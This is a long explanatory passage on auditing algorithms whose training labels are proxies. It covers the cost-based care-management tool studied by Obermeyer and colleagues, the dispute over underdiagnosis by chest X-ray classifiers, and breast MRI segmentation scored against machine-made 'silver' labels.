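The COMPAS data has no true labels to compare with the inferred ones. The inferred labels matched the recorded ones for 98% of people, which Anchlia and Choi take as a reason for confidence. This agreement is weak support because the records themselves are in doubt. It also left little room for the audit to change. The estimated violation of equalized odds for a logistic regression was 0.247 with the recorded labels and 0.251 with the inferred probabilities.

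## A care programme that predicted medical costs in place of medical need

An audit of COMPAS can give only ranges because police records contain no second source on who reoffended. By contrast, hospitals may have a patient's bills, diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings, so an auditor can check a model trained on one of these against the others. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, an audit of a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management".

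Care management programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems want them to go to the patients who would benefit most. But benefit is hard to predict because it depends on how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The tool's maker measured need by a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The tool predicts those costs from the previous year's insurance claims, using data such as age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race.

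The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their primary care doctor received a summary of the case and considered whether the programme would help. The audit used data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white and no other race, all of them insured. It counted each year of a patient's data separately, and 11.9% of these patient-years belonged to Black patients.

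### One score, checked against costs and against illness

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Costs at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Costs in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated for costs. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs, within 3% to 4% at the two points in the table. But the score was not well calibrated for illness, as Black patients at the cut-off for automatic enrolment had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score.

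Selection rates would have misled an auditor. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so the tool selected about 4.5% of Black patient-years and 2.8% of white ones. Under the four-fifths rule, white patients were the disadvantaged group. But Black patients were also sicker, averaging 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for white patients, and their higher selection rate did not make up for this. Enforcing demographic parity would have made outcomes worse for Black patients by cutting their share of the automatic places to 11.9%. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for marginalised groups.

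Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the disparity with a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better tool would probably not reach that figure, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance, and passed over white patients below the cut-off who were just as ill.

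The bias came from the gap between needing care and receiving it. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less when the specific conditions were the same. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty keeps some insured patients from using care, for example because they lack transport or can't leave work. Relations with doctors may matter too. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

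Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have underestimated Black patients' needs. Optum, which sells the tool as Impact Pro, welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*. The statement is correct, but it does not answer the criticism that cost is a biased measure of need. The industry's own testing could not have revealed the problem, because the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools of this kind by how well they predicted costs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, call bias from a mismeasured proxy harder to detect than other kinds.

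### Whether the second measure deserves trust

Medical need is what social scientists call a construct, an abstraction that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this idea to the study of algorithmic fairness and used the care tool as one of their examples. Costs are a poor measure of need because they reflect access to care as well as health. Jacobs and Wallach describe the comparison of illness at equal scores as a test of predictive validity. If predicted costs measured need, patients with equal predictions should have been about equally healthy. They also treat the low Black share of selected patients, about 18%, as a warning sign. That share proves little by itself, since it was higher than the Black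 share of the sample.

A second measure helps only if it doesn't share the first one's flaw. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can give a false sense of security, as when COMPAS scores agree with another score based on arrests. Comparing the care tool with another model that predicted medical costs would have been uninformative for the same reason.

Counts of chronic conditions may be biased in some of the same ways as costs, because patients must see a doctor to be diagnosed. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.3 a year against 4.9. If doctors therefore missed more of their illnesses, the records understate the gap in illness between the two groups. But Black patients also had more emergency visits and hospital stays, where doctors record diagnoses too, so their illnesses may not have been missed more often.

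Obermeyer and colleagues also used measurements that do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis: blood pressure and blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia. Black patients were in worse health on all five than white patients with the same score. For example, their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier medical research suggests that differences of this size correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

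Blood test results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests. If doctors tested Black patients only when they were visibly ill, the results would exaggerate the gap. Blood pressure readings are less prone to this bias because clinics take them routinely. The case for the finding rests on agreement between measures that are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

The programme could have biased the comparison by improving the health of the patients it enrolled, because their later test results would then understate how ill they had been. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect. They did not test the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most. If moderately ill patients benefit more, ranking patients by illness is also wrong, but that would not obviously justify favouring white patients.

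Few auditors find a second measure already on file, and those who study chest X-ray classifiers have paid experts to relabel images instead.

### Retraining on other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then used the hospital's data to train three models of their own that differed only in the target they predicted. Each was a lasso, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors, and started from the same 149 features, according to REFORMS's *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*, which uses the study as a worked example. The table describes the 3% of held-out cases that each model ranked highest.

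| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the other two, so a developer could have defended any of them on accuracy. But the Black share of the highest-risk group was nearly twice as large under the model trained on chronic conditions as under the one trained on total costs. Avoidable costs, those from emergency visits and hospital stays, may be the target closest to the programme's purpose, since care management works mainly by preventing crises. All the evidence supports enrolling more Black patients, but how many more depends on the target.

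Doctors' involvement did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

### When an informative feature makes decisions worse

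A developer who has to keep a proxy target can still change the inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that including every feature that might help can be the wrong choice when the target is a proxy. The usual advice is to include them all, because a model will supposedly ignore the useless ones.

They explain the mechanism with arrests. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Suppose that where people live has little effect on how often they offend. The person in the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences lead to the same record there. That person is therefore less likely to offend again, but still more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest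 but worsens its predictions of crime.

The theorem covers any proxy. Let X be the features already in the model and Z the new one. Adding Z to an ideal model of the proxy, Y, changes the mean squared error, measured against the true outcome, Y*, by

V − 2C,

where V is the average variance that Z adds to the predictions for people with the same X, and C is the average covariance between those predictions and Y* among the same people. If the target is the true outcome, C equals V, and the error falls by V. With a proxy, C can be smaller. Once it drops below half of V, the new feature does more harm than good, and if C is zero or negative, any feature that changes the predictions does harm.

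Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs, using synthetic hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. One model had 150 predictors, including past costs, age, sex and race. The other had only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model would enrol in the care programme had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients at every programme size, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

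Past costs can mislead a model in the same way that neighbourhood can. If two patients have the same diagnoses and one spent more last year because specialists were easier to reach, that patient will probably spend more next year too, even if they are no sicker. But the experiment removed demographics and past costs together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The commercial tool already left out race, so removing past costs from it might achieve less than removing both did in the experiment.

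Testing on held-out cost data would not show a developer that a feature makes predictions of medical need worse, since extra features generally improve predictions of the proxy. The developer needs to know how the feature relates to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had no record of true offending for their 25,918 felony arrest cases from one US county, so they had to simulate it. Leaving out neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about crime and hurt under others.

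### What followed

Obermeyer and colleagues took their finished analysis to the tool's maker, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted costs and predicted health, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They tested the change only on the maker's data, and the researchers described wider use as a goal for a later version.

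On 25 October 2019, within a day of publication, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company (Becker's Hospital Review, *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*). They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it (Fox 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). The demand did not specify which outcome the company should use to test for discrimination, and the tool would have passed a test based on costs.

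The Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth later addressed this gap in its *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which advises health organisations to write down what an ideal algorithm would predict before they work with any data. But *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias*, a policy paper by Ruzicka, Gomez and colleagues (2025) for the American Academy of Actuaries, still describes the tool as "less accurate" for Black patients. An actuary who took this literally and compared how accurately the tool predicts costs for each racial group would find almost nothing wrong.

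*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade other models' output, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that AI evaluators still pay little attention to construct validity. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) reports that its metric, AEquity, can identify the least biased of the three targets in the table above using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. A hospital could run such a check before building a full model if its records already include a better target than cost.

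## Chest X-ray classifiers and the dispute over underdiagnosis

The hospital that used the care programme tool could compare its bills with blood tests, but large public collections of chest X-rays rarely include a second measure like that. A radiologist writes a free-text report on each X-ray, software searches the report for mentions of disease, and developers train and test classifiers on the software's output. If the radiologist missed a disease, or the software overlooked it in the report, the disease is labelled as absent.

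In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used three of these collections to test whether classifiers miss disease more often in some groups of patients. They trained a standard image-recognition network on each collection and on all three combined. They randomly divided the patients into training, validation and test sets and gave the network only the images. Their audit focuses on one label, "no finding", which applies to an image when none of the listed diseases is marked as present.

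A positive result for the "no finding" label means healthy, the reverse of the usual convention. A false positive is therefore a patient with a recorded disease whom the classifier labels healthy, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues call the FPR for this label the underdiagnosis rate. The FNR, the share of patients recorded as healthy whom the classifier does not label healthy, is the overdiagnosis rate. The team cared most about underdiagnosis because a hospital that used such a classifier for triage would send patients wrongly labeled healthy to the back of the queue.

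| Collection | Source | Images | Patients | Sex with more underdiagnosis | Age group with most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 371,858 | 65,079 | Women | 0–20 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 223,648 | 64,740 | Women | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda | 112,120 | 30,805 | Men | Over 80 |
| All three | – | 707,626 | 129,819 | Women | 0–20 |

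Only MIMIC-CXR included data on race and insurance. In that dataset, underdiagnosis rates were higher for Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients in two underdiagnosed groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. ChestX-ray14 did not fit the pattern, perhaps because it contains few patients over 80, or because its hospital admits only people with illnesses its doctors are studying.

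In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained the same type of network on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and chose a cut-off with an overall underdiagnosis rate of 20%. In MIMIC-CXR, the rate was 25% for Black, 19% for white and 17% for Asian patients, and 21% for women and 19% for men. In CheXpert, it was 23% for Black and 20% for white patients, with no difference between the sexes.

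Groups with high underdiagnosis generally had low overdiagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence of selective bias, since random errors would have raised both rates. But a cut-off that is too lenient for one group produces the same pattern. In Glocker and colleagues' results, the AUC for "no finding" was almost the same for Black and white patients. The network therefore separated healthy from ill patients about equally well in both groups, and the gap in underdiagnosis came mostly from where the cut-off fell.

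The ranking of the groups also depends on the metric. Among patients the classifier cleared, recorded disease was less common in women than in men and in the young than in the old, because women and young patients were less likely to be ill to begin with.

### The objection, step by step

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that their labels came from clinical records and might already contain doctors' biases, which the classifiers would then amplify. Several of them had made a similar warning in *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier audit that called the labels "silver" at best. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that an audit with such labels cannot establish underdiagnosis by the classifier. Their argument has five steps:

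1. If doctors underdiagnose a group, some of its ill patients are labelled "no finding". Because the split was random, this happens equally often in the training and test data.
2. A classifier that learned the doctors' error would agree with the test labels, so the audit might show no gap.
3. A classifier that had not learned the error would disagree with the test labels in the underdiagnosed group, so the audit would show a gap.
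4. A measured gap is therefore evidence of underdiagnosis by the classifier only if the test labels are largely correct in every group.
5. In that case the training labels are largely correct too, and the classifier cannot have learned underdiagnosis from them.

Bernhardt and colleagues suggest only that this set-up can't separate bias in the classifier from bias in the data, not that the classifiers are fair.

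The starting assumption, that doctors underdiagnose some groups, has support in other areas of medicine. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite research showing that Black patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease go undiagnosed more often than white patients. But that research relied on measured airflow, so it is weak evidence about how radiologists read X-rays. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) looked for uneven human error in CheXpert by measuring how often individual radiologists disagreed with the majority. Disagreement was not disproportionate for any group, and the paper concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause of the gaps. It also notes that radiologists can't identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, so any racial bias in their reports would have to come from another source, such as the patient's notes. But disagreement is a poor measure of shared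 mistakes, because radiologists who all miss the same sign in the same group will agree with each other.

The claim that a classifier looks fair when it copies biased labels has stronger support. In the simulations in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, the signal of label bias weakened under the worst corruption because the model had learned the corrupted labels.

A correct classifier would indeed show a gap, but in the overdiagnosis rate. Like the equal classifier in the invented example of groups A and B, it would flag ill patients whom the records list as healthy, and these would count as false alarms, which here means overdiagnosis. They wouldn't affect the underdiagnosis rate, which covers only patients with a recorded disease. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the opposite pattern in women and Black patients, with more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis.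 Missed diagnoses in the records therefore can't make a correct classifier produce the gap they measured. Such errors are more likely to hide part of the gap, because the underdiagnosis rate leaves out patients whom both the doctors and the classifier overlook.

Errors in the other direction could produce the gap. If the software wrongly finds disease in the reports of healthy Black patients more often than in those of healthy white patients, a classifier that correctly clears both groups will appear to underdiagnose Black patients more often. A flawed test set can also exaggerate a real gap, as *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found with machine-made labels on breast scans.

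The last step of the objection rules out only one cause of underdiagnosis. Even with perfect training labels, a classifier can do worse for a group because it saw few examples from that group, because the group's images are harder to read, or because the cut-off used for everyone suits other patients better. But the step does weaken the claim that classifiers amplify doctors' bias, since an auditor who doesn't know how biased the doctors were can't tell whether the classifier is more biased than they were.

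Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a single reply to this critique and to *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022). According to Lee (2022), in *Diagnosis*, a news item in The Pathologist, they accepted several of the critics' points, including those about differences in disease prevalence, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of labelling software. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before using such systems in clinics. This claim is about the data, whereas the 2021 paper had also made a claim about the classifiers.

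### Population, prevalence and annotation shift

Bernhardt and colleagues distinguish three ways in which groups in these datasets may differ:

- Population shift is a difference in who the patients are. Black patients in both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are several years younger on average than white patients.
- Prevalence shift is a difference in how common each disease is.
- Annotation shift is a difference in labelling, so that similar images get different labels depending on the patient's group.

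The prevalence shift is large. In CheXpert, the share of images labelled "no finding" among women over 40 is 7% for white women and 9% for Asian and Black women. Among women under 40, it is 15% for white women, 14% for Asian women and 21% for Black women.

Such differences can affect the underdiagnosis rate even if every label is correct. Neural networks can estimate a patient's age and sex from a chest X-ray, and a network trained to predict "no finding" has a reason to use them. An ideal prediction combines the group's base rate with the evidence in the image:

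odds of "no finding" = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the image would be if the patient were healthy than if they were ill. Suppose the classifier clears anyone with at least a 30% chance of "no finding". A white woman over 40, with a base rate of 7%, then needs an image with a likelihood ratio of 5.7. A Black woman under 40, with a base rate of 21%, needs only 1.6. The classifier clears the younger woman on weaker evidence and so misses disease more often in women like her.

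Developers can correct for population and prevalence shift because the relation between image and disease stays the same across groups. They can resample or reweight the training data to match the target population, or adjust the cut-off for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues agree that separate cut-offs would easily equalise underdiagnosis, but object that this could widen the gap in overdiagnosis and that the hospital would need to know each patient's group. Small groups, such as those defined by race, sex and age together, may also have too few patients to set a reliable cut-off. The researchers add that a group is still worse off if the classifier misses its illnesses, even when it does so because those illnesses are rarer in that group.

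Annotation shift is harder to correct. Suppose radiologists label a faint shadow as disease in white patients but as normal in Black patients. Giving Black patients' images more weight, or tuning a cut-off to their labels, reproduces the error because the dataset doesn't show which shadows were disease. Bernhardt and colleagues therefore call relabelling the most effective remedy, and possibly the only one.

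The new labels may not have to cover the whole dataset. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) simulated label bias in mammograms that a network classified by breast density. In one experiment, the bias affected a majority group that the network could easily distinguish from the rest. The TPR for that group was 0.898 when the researchers set the cut-off on a validation set with clean labels, but 0.518 when the validation labels were biased too. The network had apparently still learned to rank the images well, and much of the loss in TPR came from the cut-off. The effect of label bias depended on the group's size and on how easily the network could distinguish it, so a clean validation set may not always help this much.

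### How much of the gap is case mix

Glocker and colleagues, who include all three critics, tested how much population and prevalence shift contribute to the gaps. They resampled the test sets so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence, then measured the gaps again.

| | Black, original | Black, resampled | White, original | White, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
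| Wrongly cleared, MIMIC-CXR | 25% | 21% | 19% | 20% |
| Wrongly cleared, CheXpert | 23% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion missed, MIMIC-CXR | 21% | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Pleural effusion missed, CheXpert | 29% | 28% | 23% | 22% |

The racial gap on "no finding" vanished in CheXpert and shrank from six percentage points to one in MIMIC-CXR. Matching the ages probably caused most of this reduction, because changing only the proportion of healthy images in a group doesn't change its FPR. The classifiers still missed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, five or six percentage points more often in Black patients. Both datasets record effusions less often for Black patients, so a network that picks up cues related to race may need stronger evidence to flag an effusion in them. Resampling the test set doesn't undo what the network learned in training or correct any labels.

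Glocker and colleagues also tested each network on the other dataset. In the MIMIC-CXR test set, the underdiagnosis rates on "no finding" were 25% for Black patients and 19% for white patients, whichever dataset the network was trained on. They suggest that the gap may be due to the composition of the test sets rather than bias in the model. The result is also consistent with a bias common to both datasets, which came from US hospitals and were labeled by the same software.

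Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, found a clearer effect of the test set. Their classifiers for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, did much better on men than on women when tested on ChestX-ray14, whether they had trained on that dataset or on CheXpert. This held even for classifiers trained only on women's X-rays from ChestX-ray14. Classifiers trained and tested on CheXpert did better on women. Anatomy is unlikely to explain a gap that reverses between hospitals, and cropping the breasts out of the images did not close it. Weng and colleagues conclude that some unknown property of the datasets is responsible, and list label errors as one possible cause.

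### A radiologist rereads 1,200 reports

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues checked some of the labels directly in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022). The team, which included two researchers from the 2021 audit, selected 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnic category (white, Black or other). A radiologist on the team read the text of each report and judged whether it described a healthy chest.

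The "no finding" label was right only 64.1% of the time. About 40% of the images in MIMIC-CXR have this label, so roughly one image in seven may be wrongly recorded as healthy. One likely source of error, which Weng and colleagues mention, is the phrase "no change from previous". The software can label a report containing it "no finding" even if the previous X-ray showed disease.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in label accuracy by sex, ethnic group or the combination of the two. But with about 400 reports per ethnic group, they could easily have missed a true difference of five points. Accuracy did differ by age, and was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40.

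They do not estimate how much of the measured gap these errors explain. They say only that label bias may be partly responsible for differences in performance between age groups, because their classifiers also separated healthy from ill least well in the oldest patients. This does not explain the underdiagnosis gaps in the 2021 audit, where young patients had the highest rates in MIMIC-CXR even though their labels were the most accurate, at least among adults. The label errors also can't explain the gaps by sex or race if they are equally common in every group.

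The rereading could not detect two kinds of error. The radiologist saw only reports labelled "no finding", but the underdiagnosis rate is calculated on images labelled with a disease. If the software wrongly records disease more often in some groups, this sample would not show it. The radiologist also did not see the X-rays, so could catch the software's mistakes but not those of the doctors who wrote the reports.

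Labels from X-ray images can differ quite a lot from labels from the written reports. In a set of 650 X-rays in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), two people who labelled the images found pleural effusion in 122 and 114 of them, and agreed on 136 after resolving their disagreements. Two people who labelled the reports found it in 92 and 93. Even software that understood every report perfectly would have missed about a third of the 136 effusions. The counts aren't broken down by patient group, so they don't show whether reports leave out more disease in some groups than in others.

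Zhang and colleagues also looked for a second measure of health, following Obermeyer and colleagues' audit of the care programme tool. They took 42,877 X-rays from hospital stays and checked whether each patient survived, went home within ten days of admission, and went home within seven days of the X-ray. If one group's X-rays were too often labelled "no finding", its patients should do worse than other patients with the same score. Among the ethnic groups, only patients recorded as "other" stood out, with more deaths and longer stays than their scores implied. Length of stay also differed considerably between age groups at the same score, but Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether this came from biased labels or from differences in how hospitals care for older people.

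### Equal error rates at everyone's expense

The same paper tested nine methods for making the classifiers fairer. Some push the network towards equalized odds by adding a penalty during training when its scores differ between groups among patients with the same label. Others concentrate on the group with the worst results. None of these did better for the worst-off group than balancing the training data to represent each group equally.

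Zhang and colleagues gradually increased the penalty in three of the methods that aim at equalized odds. The gaps in error rates between ethnic groups eventually closed, but only because performance fell for every group. The AUC dropped sharply and the scores became badly calibrated. Wherever a group's TPR rose, its FPR rose too, so no group got a better classifier. They recommend looking for the cause of a gap before trying to remove it, because some gaps may reflect cases that are harder to diagnose, such as those of older patients with several illnesses.

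These results were also scored against the software's labels, so a method that made the network reproduce fewer of the labels' errors would have scored worse than it deserved. This effect is unlikely to explain the large losses that came with the strongest penalties, but it could hide smaller differences between methods.

### Vision-language models scored on expert labels

Newer systems learn from X-rays paired with their written reports, without disease labels. They make a diagnosis by comparing an X-ray with sentences like "The patient has pneumonia". Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited one such system, CheXzero, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They point out that a model trained without labels should in theory inherit less bias from the people who label the X-rays. However, the model still learns from radiologists' reports,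 so what radiologists leave out also affects what it learns.

CheXzero had higher underdiagnosis rates on "no finding" for women, for Black patients and for patients aged 18 to 40. The rate was around 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. These main results come from MIMIC-CXR and its software-generated labels, so Bernhardt and colleagues' objection also applies to them.

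Yang and colleagues also used about 45,000 images labelled by radiologists or other physicians: 666 from the CheXpert test set, 5,323 from hospitals in Vietnam and 39,053 from a hospital in Spain. In the Spanish data they examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. For 31 of these, the rate of missed cases differed by more than five percentage points between the sexes, and for 45 it differed by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Errors by labelling software can't explain these gaps, but differences in prevalence might, since the model used the same cut-off for every group.

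The Spanish and Vietnamese datasets do not record race, so the evidence on race from expert labels comes only from the 666 CheXpert images. Yang and colleagues compared the model with three radiologists who had read the same images. For all three conditions in the main comparison, the model's misses were more unequal across race, sex and age groups than the radiologists' were. This design is stronger than an audit of the model alone because the model and the radiologists were assessed on the same mix of patients.

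The sample is small, though. If Black patients are as rare in the test set as in the full dataset, only about 36 of the images are of Black patients, and even fewer show any one disease. Yang and colleagues report P values as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which is too low for so few patients. The values probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the data, and they make the result look far more certain than it is.

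The comparison may also make the radiologists look fairer than they are, because other radiologists supplied the reference labels. If radiologists in general tend to overlook a disease in one group, the reference labels will omit it too, and the radiologists being tested will appear fair for the same reason that a classifier that copied its training labels would. Detecting this shared error would require evidence that does not depend on reading the X-ray, such as a diagnosis confirmed later by other means.

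## Medical scans scored against machine-made labels

The chest X-ray audits had expert labels for only a small share of their images. MAMA-MIA, a public collection of breast MRI scans, has an expert label and a machine-made label for each of its 1,506 patients, so an auditor can score one model against both and see how much the result changes. A research group at the Technical University of Denmark did this in 2025. The group then ran a similar test on neck scans and developed a way to look for label bias without expert labels.

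### Classifying every pixel

The labels in these collections are outlines. In segmentation, a model classifies every pixel of an image, or every voxel (the three-dimensional equivalent) of a scan, as part of a structure such as a tumour or as background. Each scan therefore has its own confusion matrix, which counts voxels instead of people. Background usually fills most of a scan, so a model that found no tumour at all would still classify most voxels correctly. Researchers therefore use the Dice score, which ignores correctly classified background:

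Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Here TP is the number of voxels that both the model and the label mark as tumour, FP the number that only the model marks, and FN the number that only the label marks. If an expert and a model each mark 100 voxels and agree on 80, the Dice score is 160/200, or 0.80. A related score, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of voxels that both mark by the number that either marks, here 80/120, or 0.67.

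An auditor can compare groups by their average Dice score or by their success rate, counting every scan above 0.8 as a success. An error one voxel wide along the edge takes up a larger share of a small structure than of a large one, so a group with smaller anatomy tends to score lower on both measures even if the model traces its scans equally well.

Labels made by experts are called gold labels, and those made by a machine are called silver labels. Datasets mix the two because outlining a tumour in three dimensions by hand is slow. Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2024) describe building the MAMA-MIA dataset in *A large-scale multicenter breast cancer DCE-MRI benchmark dataset with expert segmentations*. They had expert outlines for only 411 of the 1,506 cases, so they trained a network on 331 scans, used it to draft outlines for the whole collection, and had 16 experts correct the drafts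 for the other 1,095. The uncorrected drafts are the silver labels. Other collections keep machine-made outlines as they are. *The Duke University Cervical Spine MRI Segmentation Dataset (CSpineSeg)* (Zhou, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 1,255 neck scans from 1,232 patients, only 481 of whom have expert outlines.

### An age gap that grows against silver labels

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?*, first compared MAMA-MIA's silver labels with its gold ones. The average Dice score was 0.808 for the youngest patients, up to about age 40, and 0.861 for those over 55. The difference remained after they controlled for which of four collections each scan came from, although age explained only about 1% of the variation in scores. Pooling the collections could also hide gaps between ethnic groups. The largest gap in the share of high-scoring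 outlines was 3 percentage points overall but 10 within one collection.

In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, the three researchers then tested how such labels affect an audit. They trained a standard segmentation network, nnU-Net, on gold labels from 1,047 patients, with 349 in each of three age groups, and always tested it on patients it had not seen. They scored its predictions against both the gold and the silver labels. They also trained a second model on silver labels and scored it against gold ones.

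| Average Dice score | Trained on gold, scored against gold | Trained on gold, scored against silver | Trained on silver, scored against gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 | 0.730 | 0.694 | 0.680 |
| 40–55 | 0.733 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Over 55 | 0.770 | 0.750 | 0.746 |
| Age gap | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| Success rate, youngest ÷ oldest | 0.871 | 0.815 | 0.790 |

The first two columns describe the same predictions. Scoring them against silver labels lowered the result for the youngest patients by 3.6 points (hundredths of a Dice score) and for the oldest by only 2.0, because the silver outlines were less accurate for the young. The measured age gap was therefore 40% larger than the true one. The researchers call this the "biased ruler" effect. An auditor with only silver labels would have correctly identified which group the model served worse but overstated the gap, and would have reported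 a success ratio close to the four-fifths threshold.

With 349 patients per group and scores that vary this much, the true gap has a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.07. The paper gives no interval for the increase from 0.040 to 0.056, but much of the chance variation between patients should cancel out in that comparison because both figures come from the same scans and predictions.

Most of the gold labels are corrected drafts, so they are not fully independent of the silver ones either. Garrucho and colleagues acknowledge that starting from drafts may have biased the gold labels. Where an expert missed an error in the draft, the gold and silver labels share it, so the experiment probably understates how far silver labels can distort an audit.

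### Why the model does worse on young patients

The remaining experiments looked for the cause of the true gap. A shortage of young patients can't explain it, because the three age groups were equal in size.

The team next tested whether the model was sensitive to small differences in label quality. They took the cases in which two radiologists had rated the draft good and the draft closely matched the expert outline, replaced the gold labels with silver ones in a single age group, and retrained the model. The gap was 0.042 when they swapped the young patients' labels and 0.057 when they swapped the older patients' labels. The paper describes the gap as stable, but 0.057 is about as far from 0.040 as the biased ruler's 0.056. The test was also mild because it used only silver labels that were already close to gold.

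In another experiment, each age group had 143 easy and 206 hard cases, with difficulty judged by the radiologists' ratings and by how well the draft matched the expert outline. The gap was still 0.036, so it isn't explained by young patients having more hard cases. The researchers conclude that young patients' tumours are qualitatively different. They were 66% larger on average than older patients' tumours and varied more in size, and earlier work suggests that denser breast tissue obscures their edges. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments tested it directly.

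Training on silver labels widened the true gap to 0.066 and lowered the success ratio to below 0.8. The paper concludes that the model learned and amplified the bias in the labels. A wider gap makes sense because the young patients' labels were the least accurate, but the size of the increase is less certain. Training entirely on silver labels moved the gap by 0.026, but retraining with a few nearly identical labels had already moved it by 0.017.

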